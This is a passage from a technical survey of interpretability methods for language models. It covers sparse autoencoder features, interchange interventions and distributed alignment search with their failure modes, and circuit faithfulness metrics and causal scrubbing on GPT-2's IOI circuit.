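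The explanation also predicts that a penalty on the size of activations should help, because the pair above needs a total activation of 141, while a single feature needs 100. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. They also subtracted the component along $v$ before training the SAE and added it back afterwards, which raised the share from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in all the affected models, including some with a milder form of the problem. For an existing SAE, omitting from the ranking any feature that points even slightly along $v$ worked almost as well.

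Massive activations do not explain all seed dependence, however, since only 44–68% of all features had a match in another run even after the correction. The reversal that Delisle and Tan found mainly concerns the top-ranked features. Across all features, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation, which is easier to reconcile with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features matter more.

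The same large values can make an SAE look more accurate than it is. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, but almost all of that was along the single direction $v$. The SAEs left 33% of the variance outside $v$ unexplained.

### What a feature does when it is active

A feature may be active on every mention of Paris without the model using it for anything. Even when removing it has an effect, that effect may differ between contexts.

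Hoang and colleagues tested this by removing the same feature in up to 64 contexts. For feature $j$, with activation $z_j$ and direction $d_j$, they compared the logits with and without it in each context $c$:

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \text{logits}^{(c)}(\hat h - z_j d_j) - \text{logits}^{(c)}(\hat h).$$

They compared two versions of the reconstructed state $\hat h$, rather than comparing one with the original state $h$, so that the SAE's reconstruction error would not count as an effect of the feature. If the feature always pushes the logits in the same direction, the average cosine similarity between the $\Delta$s from different contexts is close to 1.

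They distinguish value-like features, which carry the same information wherever they are active, from pointer-like features, which support the same operation on whatever the context supplies. They counted features as value-like if they help change which country Gemma-2-2B assigns to a city, and as pointer-like if they were active on at least 90% of the examples in tasks such as copying a random word from earlier in the prompt. The table adds up their results for three kinds of SAE, leaving out 8,750 value-like features with fewer than eight usable contexts.

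| Effect on the logits | Value-like features | Pointer-like features |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 | 3 |
| A few shared dimensions | 2,032 | 3 |
| Opposite directions or several clusters | 26 | 0 |
| Diffuse or high-dimensional | 2,589 | 74 |
| No category fitted | 5,960 | 159 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

Effects along a single consistent direction were rare in both groups. About 19% of the value-like features had effects confined to a few dimensions, compared with 1% of the pointer-like ones. More than half of the features in each group fitted no category. All the results come from one layer of one model, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

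A feature with a diffuse effect can still be important. In a task where the model has to find a trigger word and output its label, removing nine pointer-like features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, whereas removing nine similarly active features chosen at random left it at 93.6% on average. A feature with a diffuse effect can also act consistently. For example, a feature might always raise the logit of the name to be copied. It would raise "Mary" in one sentence and "Anna" in the next, so its effects would lie in different directions and their average cosine would be zero, even though the feature does the same job each time. The logit difference between the right name and its rival would show this consistency, because it measures each effect relative to the sentence's own answer.

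Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, take a different approach and predict a feature's effects from the weights, without running any text. A feature has an encoder vector $e_j$, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction $d_j$, which is what it adds to the residual stream. Leaving out normalisation, they compute

$$W_E\,e_j, \qquad W_U\,d_j, \qquad W_Q\,d_j, \qquad W_K\,d_j .$$

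The first product uses the token embeddings $W_E$ and gives the words most likely to activate the feature. The second gives the words the feature directly promotes. The other two use the query and key matrices of a head in the next layer. The query product indicates whether the feature changes which positions the head attends to, and the key product indicates whether it changes how much attention the feature's own position receives.

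By Liu and Deng's criteria, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models promote a coherent group of words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". This share depends on thresholds they chose by inspection. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate matrices for reading and producing words, features in early layers mostly recognise input words and those in late layers mostly promote output words. The usual descriptions of features, written from the passages where a feature is active, do not distinguish between these two roles.

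Removing features largely confirmed the predictions. For 88–100% of the features tested in each layer, removing the feature changed the predicted word's logit more than removing a comparable feature did. Removing features with a predicted role in attention also affected attention much more than removing comparable features did. But Liu and Deng tested each feature only on the prompt that activated it most, so their results are compatible with the variation across contexts that Hoang and colleagues found.

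### Checking a description

Suppose a researcher proposes that a feature in GPT-2 small represents "a name that has already occurred". Before looking for its effects, the researcher can test the description on texts that differ from the original sentence in one respect at a time. The feature's activation at the last word should follow this pattern:

| Text up to the tested word | Expected | Otherwise the feature may respond to |
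|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John | active | something else entirely |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Tom | inactive | any name in this position |
| When Anna and Tom went to the school, Anna | active | particular names, such as "John" |
| The store closed early, so the staff left the store | inactive | any repeated word |
| The court heard Smith's appeal and rejected it. Smith | active | repeated names in one kind of text only |

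The test should include passages where the feature is only weakly active. Ronge and colleagues quote a warning from researchers at Anthropic that a feature's low activations may have unrelated meanings, which a description based on the passages that activate it most strongly would miss.

When many features are tested against one concept, some will match it by chance. At a 5% significance level, about 1,600 of 32,000 features would pass even if none had anything to do with the concept. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, artificial copies that imitate the correlations among the real features but contain no information of their own about the concept.

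Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M and recorded them on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. A classifier then learned to predict the labels from the features and their knockoffs together. If it gives feature $j$ the weight $\beta_j$ and its knockoff the weight $\tilde\beta_j$, the feature's score is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j| .$$

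A feature that has no bearing on the labels is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features that score $-t$ or lower is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant ones score $t$ or higher. The method selects every feature that scores at least $t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q ,$$

where $q$ is the proportion of false discoveries the researcher will accept. With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. No more than 11 can have scored −0.158 or lower, since a twelfth would have pushed the ratio above 0.1.

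The 10% is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, so the proportion of false discoveries among these 129 features could be higher. The figure also depends on modelling the features' distribution correctly, and Enkhbayar used a Gaussian distribution even though SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. He concludes that the other 75% of the features carry no relevant signal, but a feature can fail this test because the sample is too small or because another feature carries the same information. The labels describe the reviews rather than the model's behaviour, so a researcher would still have to remove the 129 features and see what changes to find out whether Pythia-70M uses any of them when it writes about a film.

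## Testing a proposed algorithm by swapping internal values

A researcher can know what each component does without knowing what procedure the components carry out together. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing hypotheses about that procedure. In this framework, a network counts as implementing an algorithm if changing corresponding intermediate values has the same effect on both. The researcher writes the hypothesized algorithm as a small program, decides which part of the network's internal state should hold each variable, makes the same change in the program and the network, and compares their outputs.

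Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it starts with the first two:

$$s = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y = s + x_3 .$$

For the base input (1, 2, 3), the program computes $s = 3$ and $y = 6$. For the source input (4, 5, 6), it computes $s = 9$ and $y = 15$. If the researcher runs the program on the base input but sets $s$ to 9, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), replacing the part of its state that should hold $s$ with the same part from its run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network will answer 12 rather than 6 or 15, the correct answers for the two inputs.

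Researchers call this an interchange intervention. It is activation patching with a specific prediction. The output must change to 12 if the hypothesis is right, and any other change counts against it.

This pair of inputs is a weaker test than it looks. Every number in the source is 3 higher than in the base, so a network that first added the last two numbers, or the first and the third, would also answer 12. The source (4, 6, 9) distinguishes between these orders:

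| What the swapped part of the state holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 12 | 13 |
| $x_2 + x_3$ | 12 | 16 |
| $x_1 + x_3$ | 12 | 15 |
| the complete sum | 15 | 19 |
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The researcher therefore repeats the swap with many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the network's answer after the swap equals the program's:

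$$\text{IIA} = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf 1\big[\,y_{\text{network}}(b_i, s_i) = y_{\text{program}}(b_i, s_i)\,\big],$$

where $b_i$ and $s_i$ are the base and source inputs of pair $i$.

The same test works for sentences. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses an IOI algorithm with a single intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name. In the running example, John is named second, so it outputs "Mary". If the source sentence is "When Anna and Tom went to the school, Anna gave a book to", copying the variable's value from it into the running example should make the network answer "John", a name that does not occur in the source.

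If half the source sentences have the same structure as their base sentence, the swap should leave the output unchanged for that half. A swap that does nothing would then score 50% on a network that is good at the task, so an IIA of 60% on such a sample would be weak evidence.

### Learning which part of the state to swap

A variable may be spread over many neurons, each of which also responds to other things. To separate it from the rest, the researcher applies an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that rewrites the internal state $h$ in new coordinates. If the first $k$ coordinates stand for the variable, the swapped state is

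$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\,[\phi(h_s)]_{1..k},\ [\phi(h_b)]_{k+1..d}\,\big),$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the states in the base and source runs and $d$ is the number of coordinates. The variable's coordinates come from the source and all the others from the base.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Geiger and colleagues, learns the map:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and the number $k$ of coordinates for the variable.
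2. Start from a random orthogonal map, which changes the axes but not lengths or angles.
3. For many pairs of inputs, swap the variable in the program and note the answer. Make the matching swap in the network and adjust the map to make the program's answer more probable. The network's own weights do not change.
4. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in training.

With one coordinate, the map amounts to a single direction $v$ of length 1, and the swap becomes

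$$h' = h_b + \langle v,\ h_s - h_b\rangle\, v .$$

It measures how much the two runs differ along $v$ and moves the base state by that amount along $v$.

DAS selects a direction because swapping internal values along it gives the predicted outputs. A high score therefore shows that such a direction exists, but the network may not use it when nobody intervenes.

### Directions that the network does not use

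*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes how such a direction can arise. It combines two perpendicular directions of length 1:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\big).$$

The state differs between the two prompts along the disconnected direction, but this difference doesn't affect any later part of the network. Changing the state along the dormant direction could change the answer, but the state has the same value along that direction for both prompts.

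Take a state with just these two coordinates, with the base at $(-1, 0)$ and the source at $(1, 0)$. Swapping along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt2\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The second coordinate, the only one that affects the answer, is now 1, although it was 0 in both runs. If the researcher swaps the whole state instead, the result is $(1, 0)$ and the answer stays the same.

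MLP blocks have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' state have no effect on anything later. The paper used DAS to find a direction in one MLP block that seemed to carry the position of a name in IOI sentences, even though the block contributes very little to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. It also reports a direction in the residual stream that does seem to carry this position, based on further experiments as well as the swap.

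The problem also affects methods that edit facts stored in a model. A small update to one weight matrix can change a stored fact even when the matrix is in a layer that does not seem to store it. The paper shows that swapping values along one direction is nearly equivalent to such an edit, so the edit may work by activating a dormant direction. A successful edit would then be poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

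The network might actually represent the variable in these blocks, but twice and with opposite signs. In the example, swapping along the perpendicular direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ gives $(0,-1)$, so the two directions have opposite effects that cancel when the whole state changes. The paper argues that this is implausible as a general explanation because nearly every MLP block between two components that exchange information would have to contain such a pair.

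According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Wu and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that a genuine representation can also lie partly in directions that don't affect later layers. For example, an earlier layer might write a feature along $(1,1)$ while later layers depend only on the second coordinate. The first coordinate would then have no effect, but the network would still be using the feature.

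This is a good reason not to reject a direction just because part of it is disconnected, but it does not make the example above genuine. Swapping the whole state changes the answer in Wu and colleagues' case, because the two prompts differ in the second coordinate, but it changes nothing in the illusory case. Both sides can therefore use this experiment to tell the two cases apart, even if they disagree about what counts as a faithful direction.

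### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Standard DAS uses orthogonal maps, so it can only find variables that occupy a flat subspace of the internal state. Networks seem to store some information in other ways, which is a reason to allow curved, nonlinear maps too. But Sutter and colleagues prove that if the researcher allows every invertible map, one of them will align any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

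1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different internal states, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some internal state would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give every variable of the algorithm its own place, in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues show that randomly initialised transformers almost surely satisfy the second, if one ignores numerical rounding. The third can fail in principle, but language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabulary.

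The three-number example gives an intuition for the result. After a swap, the coordinates for $s$ come from one input and the rest from another, a combination that may never occur in a normal run. An unrestricted map can convert this combination back into a state that makes the network answer 12, and it can do the same for every other pair of inputs, like a lookup table. The network can therefore pass the test without adding the first two numbers before the third, as long as it keeps its inputs distinct and can produce the answers.

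Maps with this much freedom exist, but training might not find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn some, using reversible neural networks as nonlinear maps. Their first task asks whether two comparisons agree:

$$y = \big[(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)\big],$$

where each $x$ is a list of four numbers. They trained a small three-layer network on this task and tested the hypothesis that it works out the two comparisons separately before combining them. With orthogonal maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the two results were no longer separately available there. With nonlinear maps, IIA was close to its maximum in all three layers. Someone who used only nonlinear maps would have missed the difference between layers.

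The most flexible map also reached an IIA above 80% on a network with random weights. However, for a rival algorithm that stores a copy of $x_1$ and then computes the answer in one step, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the nonlinear map, since the network's state still contained $x_1$.

They also tested the IOI algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models had learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes. The alignment was perfect for models with random weights. These models violate the fifth condition of the theorem, so the experiments show that the problem extends beyond the cases the proof covers.

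The 410-million-parameter model began to learn IOI at around training step 3,000. A nonlinear map with eight layers had near-perfect IIA from before the first step to the end of training. The IIA of an orthogonal map rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end. The orthogonal map therefore seems the better guide to what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that the orthogonal map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

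Researchers have no general rule for deciding how flexible the map should be. A restricted map may produce a low score only because the network stores the variable in a form the map cannot capture, but a flexible map can produce a high score for an algorithm that the network does not run.

### Linear maps that join unrelated properties

Restricting the map to linear functions does not guarantee that its variable is genuine. Sutter and colleagues (2026) show that a linear map can join a direction that distinguishes inputs by one property to a direction that controls an unrelated output. They call the result a parasite feature.

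As an illustration, suppose a language model represents the gender of a sentence's subject in one coordinate and its number in another. Masculine subjects have a first coordinate of $-2$ and feminine subjects $2$. The second coordinate is $-1$ for singular and $1$ for plural, and the model uses it to choose between "is" and "are". The base sentence begins "The man next to the counter" and the source "The woman next to the counter", so

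$$h_b = (-2, -1), \qquad h_s = (2, -1).$$

The states differ by $(4, 0)$. Swapping along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives

$$h' = (-2,-1) + \tfrac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1) = (-2,-1) + (2,2) = (0,1).$$

The second coordinate now has the value it would have for a plural subject, and the model writes "are", although both sentences have singular subjects. If the source is another sentence about a man, nothing changes. The results of the swaps therefore match the algorithm "use a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one", even though no competent model of English runs it.

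The arithmetic is the same as for a dormant direction, but the network normally uses both of these coordinates. It uses gender to choose between "he" and "she" and number to choose the verb form. Looking for usually inactive directions would therefore not reveal the problem. The feature is spurious because the swap introduces the link between gender and verb number.

An orthogonal map can only do this if the two groups are far enough apart. Let $\lambda$ be the amount by which the number coordinate moves for each unit of difference in gender. For a direction at angle $\varphi$ to the gender axis,

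$$\lambda = \cos\varphi\,\sin\varphi \le \tfrac12 ,$$

so the swap above, at 45°, has the largest possible effect. If the genders differed by only 1 unit instead of 4, it would move the number coordinate from $-1$ to $-0.5$, and the verb would stay singular. General linear maps do not have this limit, because they can measure a difference along one direction and write it, magnified, along another.

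The magnification still has to suit all the sentences at once. If the states vary a little, a swap between genders must always push the number coordinate past zero, but a swap within one gender must never do so. Suppose masculine subjects lie between $-2.1$ and $-1.9$ and feminine ones between $1.9$ and $2.1$. Differences between genders are then at least 3.8 and differences within a gender at most 0.2, so any $\lambda$ with

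$$\frac{1}{3.8} < \lambda < \frac{1}{0.2}$$

will work. Sutter and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It requires a direction that separates the groups, a different direction that steers the output, and groups that are compact enough compared with the distance between them.

They then trained maps for the false agreement rule on the language model Pythia-1B. These maps consisted of an orthogonal map followed by a linear map on two coordinates, so they were only slightly more flexible than standard DAS. In many layers, the learned swaps strongly shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs on test sentences. Orthogonal maps had a weaker but noticeable effect.

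The benefit of the added flexibility varied between models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap with the more flexible map multiplied the odds in favour of the intended verb form by about 17 on average, compared with about 8 for an orthogonal map. In GPT-2 Medium, the best orthogonal map did slightly better than the flexible one, at about 13 compared with 12, so the same problem can affect standard DAS, which uses an orthogonal map.

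A parasite feature can support a plausible hypothesis as well as an implausible one, such as that gender determines verb number. When a person adds 27 and 64, the units sum to 11, so they write 1 and carry 1 to the tens. If a language model has an internal carry variable, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The MIB benchmark includes this variable as a reasonable guess about how Llama 3.1 8B adds, but searches using orthogonal maps fail to find it. Using a more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues found a direction at layer 20 where swapping values gave the predicted answers.

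Removing the plane that contains this direction lowered the model's arithmetic accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. So the model does not seem to need the plane to add, although backup components might have hidden a larger loss. The result counts against this particular carry direction, but as Sutter and colleagues point out, the model could still represent the carry in a nonlinear form.

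### When a part changes the output more than the whole

On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, swapping the direction that DAS learns typically has two to three times the effect of swapping the entire internal state at the same place. A larger effect therefore doesn't always mean a better explanation, since part of the state can't explain more than all of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) trace most of the extra effect to the way DAS learns in *Whose Effect Is It?*

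Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the two states, and let $w$ be the gradient of the logit difference. As in attribution patching, multiplying the change in the state by the gradient gives an approximate effect for swapping along a direction $d$:

$$e(d) \approx \langle w, d\rangle\,\langle d, \Delta\rangle .$$

If one divides the state into perpendicular directions, the effects of swapping along each direction add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. Swapping along one direction can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole state only if the effects of the other directions add up to a negative number.

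In an example from the paper, $\Delta = (1,0)$ and $w = (1,1)$. Swapping the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does swapping along the first axis. Swapping along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has a larger effect, 1.207, because it also moves the second coordinate by 0.354, even though this coordinate is the same in both runs. Swapping along the perpendicular direction moves the second coordinate by $-0.354$ and has an effect of $-0.207$. A method that rewards large effects would therefore choose the halfway direction over the first axis, although the states differ only along the first axis.

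How large the excess can become depends on the angle $\theta$ between $\Delta$ and $w$. For a single pair of inputs,

$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole state}} \approx \frac12\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\Big).$$

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle at the final position after the last layer, using the average difference over many pairs. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, for which the formula gives a ratio of about 3.3.

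DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the intended answer becomes more probable, so it rewards a larger effect than the network's own. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this explanation by replacing the loss with a squared error, which is lowest when the swap changes the output exactly as much as replacing the whole input does. At the final position, swapping the whole state has the same effect as replacing the whole input, so we know exactly how large the effect should be.

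The experiment covered 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. When the direction was learned with cross-entropy, swapping it had a larger effect than swapping the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole-state effect. When training started from the same random directions but used squared error, the effect was typically within a few per cent of the whole-state effect.

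The whole state could be the misleading measure if it contains a second feature that opposes the one of interest, since DAS would then be right to leave that feature out. In CausalGym's number-agreement tasks, the noun could have been such a feature, because the two subjects differ in the noun as well as its number, as with "senators" and "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that differed only in number. The excess was about the same, and changing only the noun had no effect on average, so an opposing effect of the noun does not explain the excess here.

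In earlier layers of six small models, swapping the direction found by cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. For a set of film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping the whole state at the verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of replacing the review, while swapping only the DAS direction produced 86%. A map of the network based on DAS scores would mark this place as important for sentiment, although little of the sentiment normally passes through it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze the later attention patterns, the total excess of DAS effects over whole-state effects fell by 58% across all the places tested. Much of the excess therefore comes from a learned direction drawing attention to a position that would otherwise receive little.

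IIA often conceals this kind of excess because, like any accuracy measure, it registers only which answer wins.

### Checking a high score

Suppose DAS finds a direction in GPT-2 small that seems to record whether the giver was named first or second, with an IIA close to 100%. A quick check is to swap the whole state at the same place, using a source prompt that keeps the names but changes the giver, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" hardly changes, the learned direction has an effect that the state does not normally have. Other positions may carry the same information, so Tanyel and Ayvaz also measure what a position adds when they swap it together with one other part of the sentence.

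Swapping the whole state is less helpful for a variable like the carry. To test for a carry in 27 + 64, we could use 20 + 61 as the source, which has the same tens digits and an answer with the same final digit, but no carry. Swapping only the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. But 81 is also the answer to 20 + 61, so replacing enough of the state would produce it whether or not the network has a carry variable.

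It also helps to start with the most restricted map and report how the score changes as the map becomes more flexible. If only a flexible map works, Sutter and colleagues' 2026 paper offers a way to examine the result. They moved states to many points in the map's two-dimensional plane and recorded the output at each point. For ordinary number agreement, the states for singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. A right angle suggests that the two directions are unrelated but does not prove it.

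Testing on held-out inputs exposes only some errors. When Sutter and colleagues tested a nonlinear map for IOI on names absent from training, IIA was low, as expected if the map had memorised particular combinations. A parasite feature can pass the same test, because a new sentence about a woman has the same gender coordinate as the old ones. In another of the 2026 experiments, a map learned to use the topic of a review, food or entertainment, to control whether Llama 3.1 8B called the review positive or negative. On reviews made entirely of new nouns and adjectives, swapping the topic still made the intended label about 37 times as probable relative to the other one. The excess effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz studied also persisted on held-out inputs. On IOI sentences from new templates with two names, the DAS swap still had a larger effect than swapping the whole state in all 13 cases.

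The most direct way to test whether the method is too permissive is to give it a hypothesis the researcher knows is false. For the carry, Sutter and colleagues tested whether their map could use the same signal to change the answer by 1, 2 and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. No sensible method of addition does this, but the map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. Its success with 10 is therefore very weak evidence of a carry variable.

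For IOI, a false hypothesis might be that the model chooses the first name if the story takes place in a store and the second if it takes place in a school. The researcher would train DAS on this rule with the same kind of map, layer and number of examples as for the rule about the giver. If the false rule scored nearly as well, the score for the giver rule would not show that the model uses information about the giver. An untrained copy of GPT-2 small is also a useful control.

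## Judging whether a circuit accounts for the behaviour

Those who propose a circuit, such as the 26 heads for IOI, claim that these heads can do the task by themselves, that the model uses no other heads for it, and that each of the 26 contributes. Wang and colleagues proposed a separate measure for each claim, called faithfulness, completeness and minimality respectively.

All three compare average logit differences. Let $F(M)$ be the average for the full model, and $F(C)$ the average when mean ablation removes every head outside the circuit $C$. Write $M\setminus K$ and $C\setminus K$ for the model and the circuit after ablating a further set of heads $K$. A circuit is faithful if

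$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. For the IOI circuit, which keeps 87% of the model's logit difference, it is 0.46.

A faithful circuit can still be only half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two separate groups of heads, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either is enough to give a logit difference of 3. Then $F(M) = F(C_1) = 3$, so $C_1$ is perfectly faithful even though the model also uses $C_2$. The omission becomes visible when the researcher ablates $C_1$ in both. Nothing is left of the circuit, and its logit difference falls to 0, but the model still has $C_2$ and stays at 3. A circuit is complete if

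$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit.

Minimality concerns the opposite error, including heads that do nothing. A circuit is minimal if for every head $v$ there is some set $K$ of the other heads for which

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ matters because of backups. In the circuit made of both groups, removing one head of $C_1$ changes nothing while $C_2$ is intact. After ablating $C_2$, removing the same head lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0, so the head does belong in the circuit.

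The IOI circuit has too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tested ten random subsets, each class of heads, and ten subsets built one head at a time to make the incompleteness as large as possible. The circuit did well on the first two kinds, but on the third, the gap between circuit and model reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the subsets had in common. The circuit did better on minimality, since every head had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference for some $K$, although 1% is a small effect.

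Faithfulness is not enough, because a faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit with 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the Backup and Negative Name Movers and the weaker early heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. But when they ablated the same random subsets or whole classes of heads in the model and in this circuit, the model did much better, which showed that the circuit was incomplete. A search for the worst subsets found similarly large gaps for the 13-head and 26-head circuits. The completeness tests therefore favour the 26 heads over the 13, but they also suggest that the 26 are not the whole mechanism.

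### Causal scrubbing

These measures treat a circuit as a list of heads, so they would give the same scores even if the description of every head were wrong. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that also tests the descriptions. A hypothesis about a component implies that some changes to its output should make no difference to the model's behaviour. If a head's output matters only because it records the place of the first "John", it should be possible to replace that output with the head's output on any other sentence where the repeated name first occurs in the same place.

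1. State which parts of the network matter and which property of the input each part represents.
2. For each of these parts, pick a random input that agrees with the original on that property. For every other part, pick any input at all.
3. Run the model with the parts' values taken from these inputs, working back from the output so that even the inputs to a single part can come from different sentences.
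4. Measure how much of the model's performance is left.

Researchers make the same kind of swap in an interchange intervention, but there they predict a specific change in the answer, whereas in causal scrubbing they predict no change, no matter how many of the swaps permitted under the hypothesis they make.

Wang and colleagues tested the S-Inhibition Heads on sentences with new names but with the repeated name in the same position, which amounts to a single step of this procedure. If the heads sent only the position, the logit difference should have stayed at 3.55. It fell to 2.45, so by this measure the hypothesis recovers 69% of the original difference.

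Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the series of posts that introduced the method, applies it to induction in a small language model and to a model that checks whether brackets balance. According to a set of notes on the work, *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, the researchers' first hypothesis about induction recovered only 35% of the model's performance. Allowing attention to depend on three consecutive tokens instead of one, and revising what the heads' queries and values depend on, raised the figure to 86%. An explanation can evidently identify the right heads but leave out most of what they respond to.

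The hypothesis "everything matters" always passes causal scrubbing because it permits no replacements, so the method needs some limit on the size or detail of the hypothesis. A full scrub can also take too much computation. If one head feeds two later heads, the scrub needs a separate copy of it for each, and so on along every path through the network. A path through GPT-2 small can use any one of 12 heads, or none, in each of 12 layers, which gives $13^{12}$ paths, about 23 trillion, without counting the MLP blocks. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) leaves such tests out of its experiments because they are often intractable.

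### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Researchers therefore mostly rely on faithfulness, which is easy to measure but depends on how they ablate the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues identify six choices: how finely to divide the model into parts, whether to ablate parts, connections or paths, what value to insert, whether to treat token positions separately, whether to destroy the behaviour in the base run or restore it in the source run, and whether to alter the circuit or everything else. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two made all six choices the same way.

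They then varied some of these choices, along with other details of the evaluation, for the IOI circuit. The original method had given 87%.

| Change to the evaluation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | much higher |
| Insert values from one three-name sentence instead of an average | lower |
| Do not distinguish between token positions | lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | higher |
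| Use only sentences that name the giver first | higher than with the giver second |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at specific positions, the median score was well over 100%. A circuit with such a score is no more faithful than one that scores well below 100%. They think this form of ablation best represents Wang and colleagues' hypothesis.

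The last row of the table matters because averaging before or after calculating percentages can change the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 5 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives a score of 5/5.5, or 91%. Calculating the percentages first gives 80% and 200%, which average to 140%. Both are reasonable summaries, but only the first makes the circuit look slightly weaker than the model.

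The inserted value can also affect which connections appear to belong to the circuit, as Miller and colleagues demonstrate with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a program instead of training. The model reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token, which the model needs but which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection appears to be part of the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with identical information from another input, so the connection seems to play no part. An earlier comparison had searched with resample ablation but used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and three search methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the resample-ablation circuit as the correct answer instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

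Neither circuit is wrong. The connection belongs in the circuit only if working out the position is part of the task. Similarly, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 small produce a name at all, and mean ablation suits one who takes that for granted. A faithfulness score reported without its ablation method is therefore close to meaningless, and scores from different methods are not comparable.

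### Inputs on which the circuit fails

An average can also hide a circuit that does too well on some inputs and too badly on others. When Miller and colleagues scored individual IOI sentences, the middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of per cent. Such extreme scores can arise when the model hardly prefers either name. For example, if the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. But such small differences don't explain the spread in the middle half so easily, and Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual sentences.

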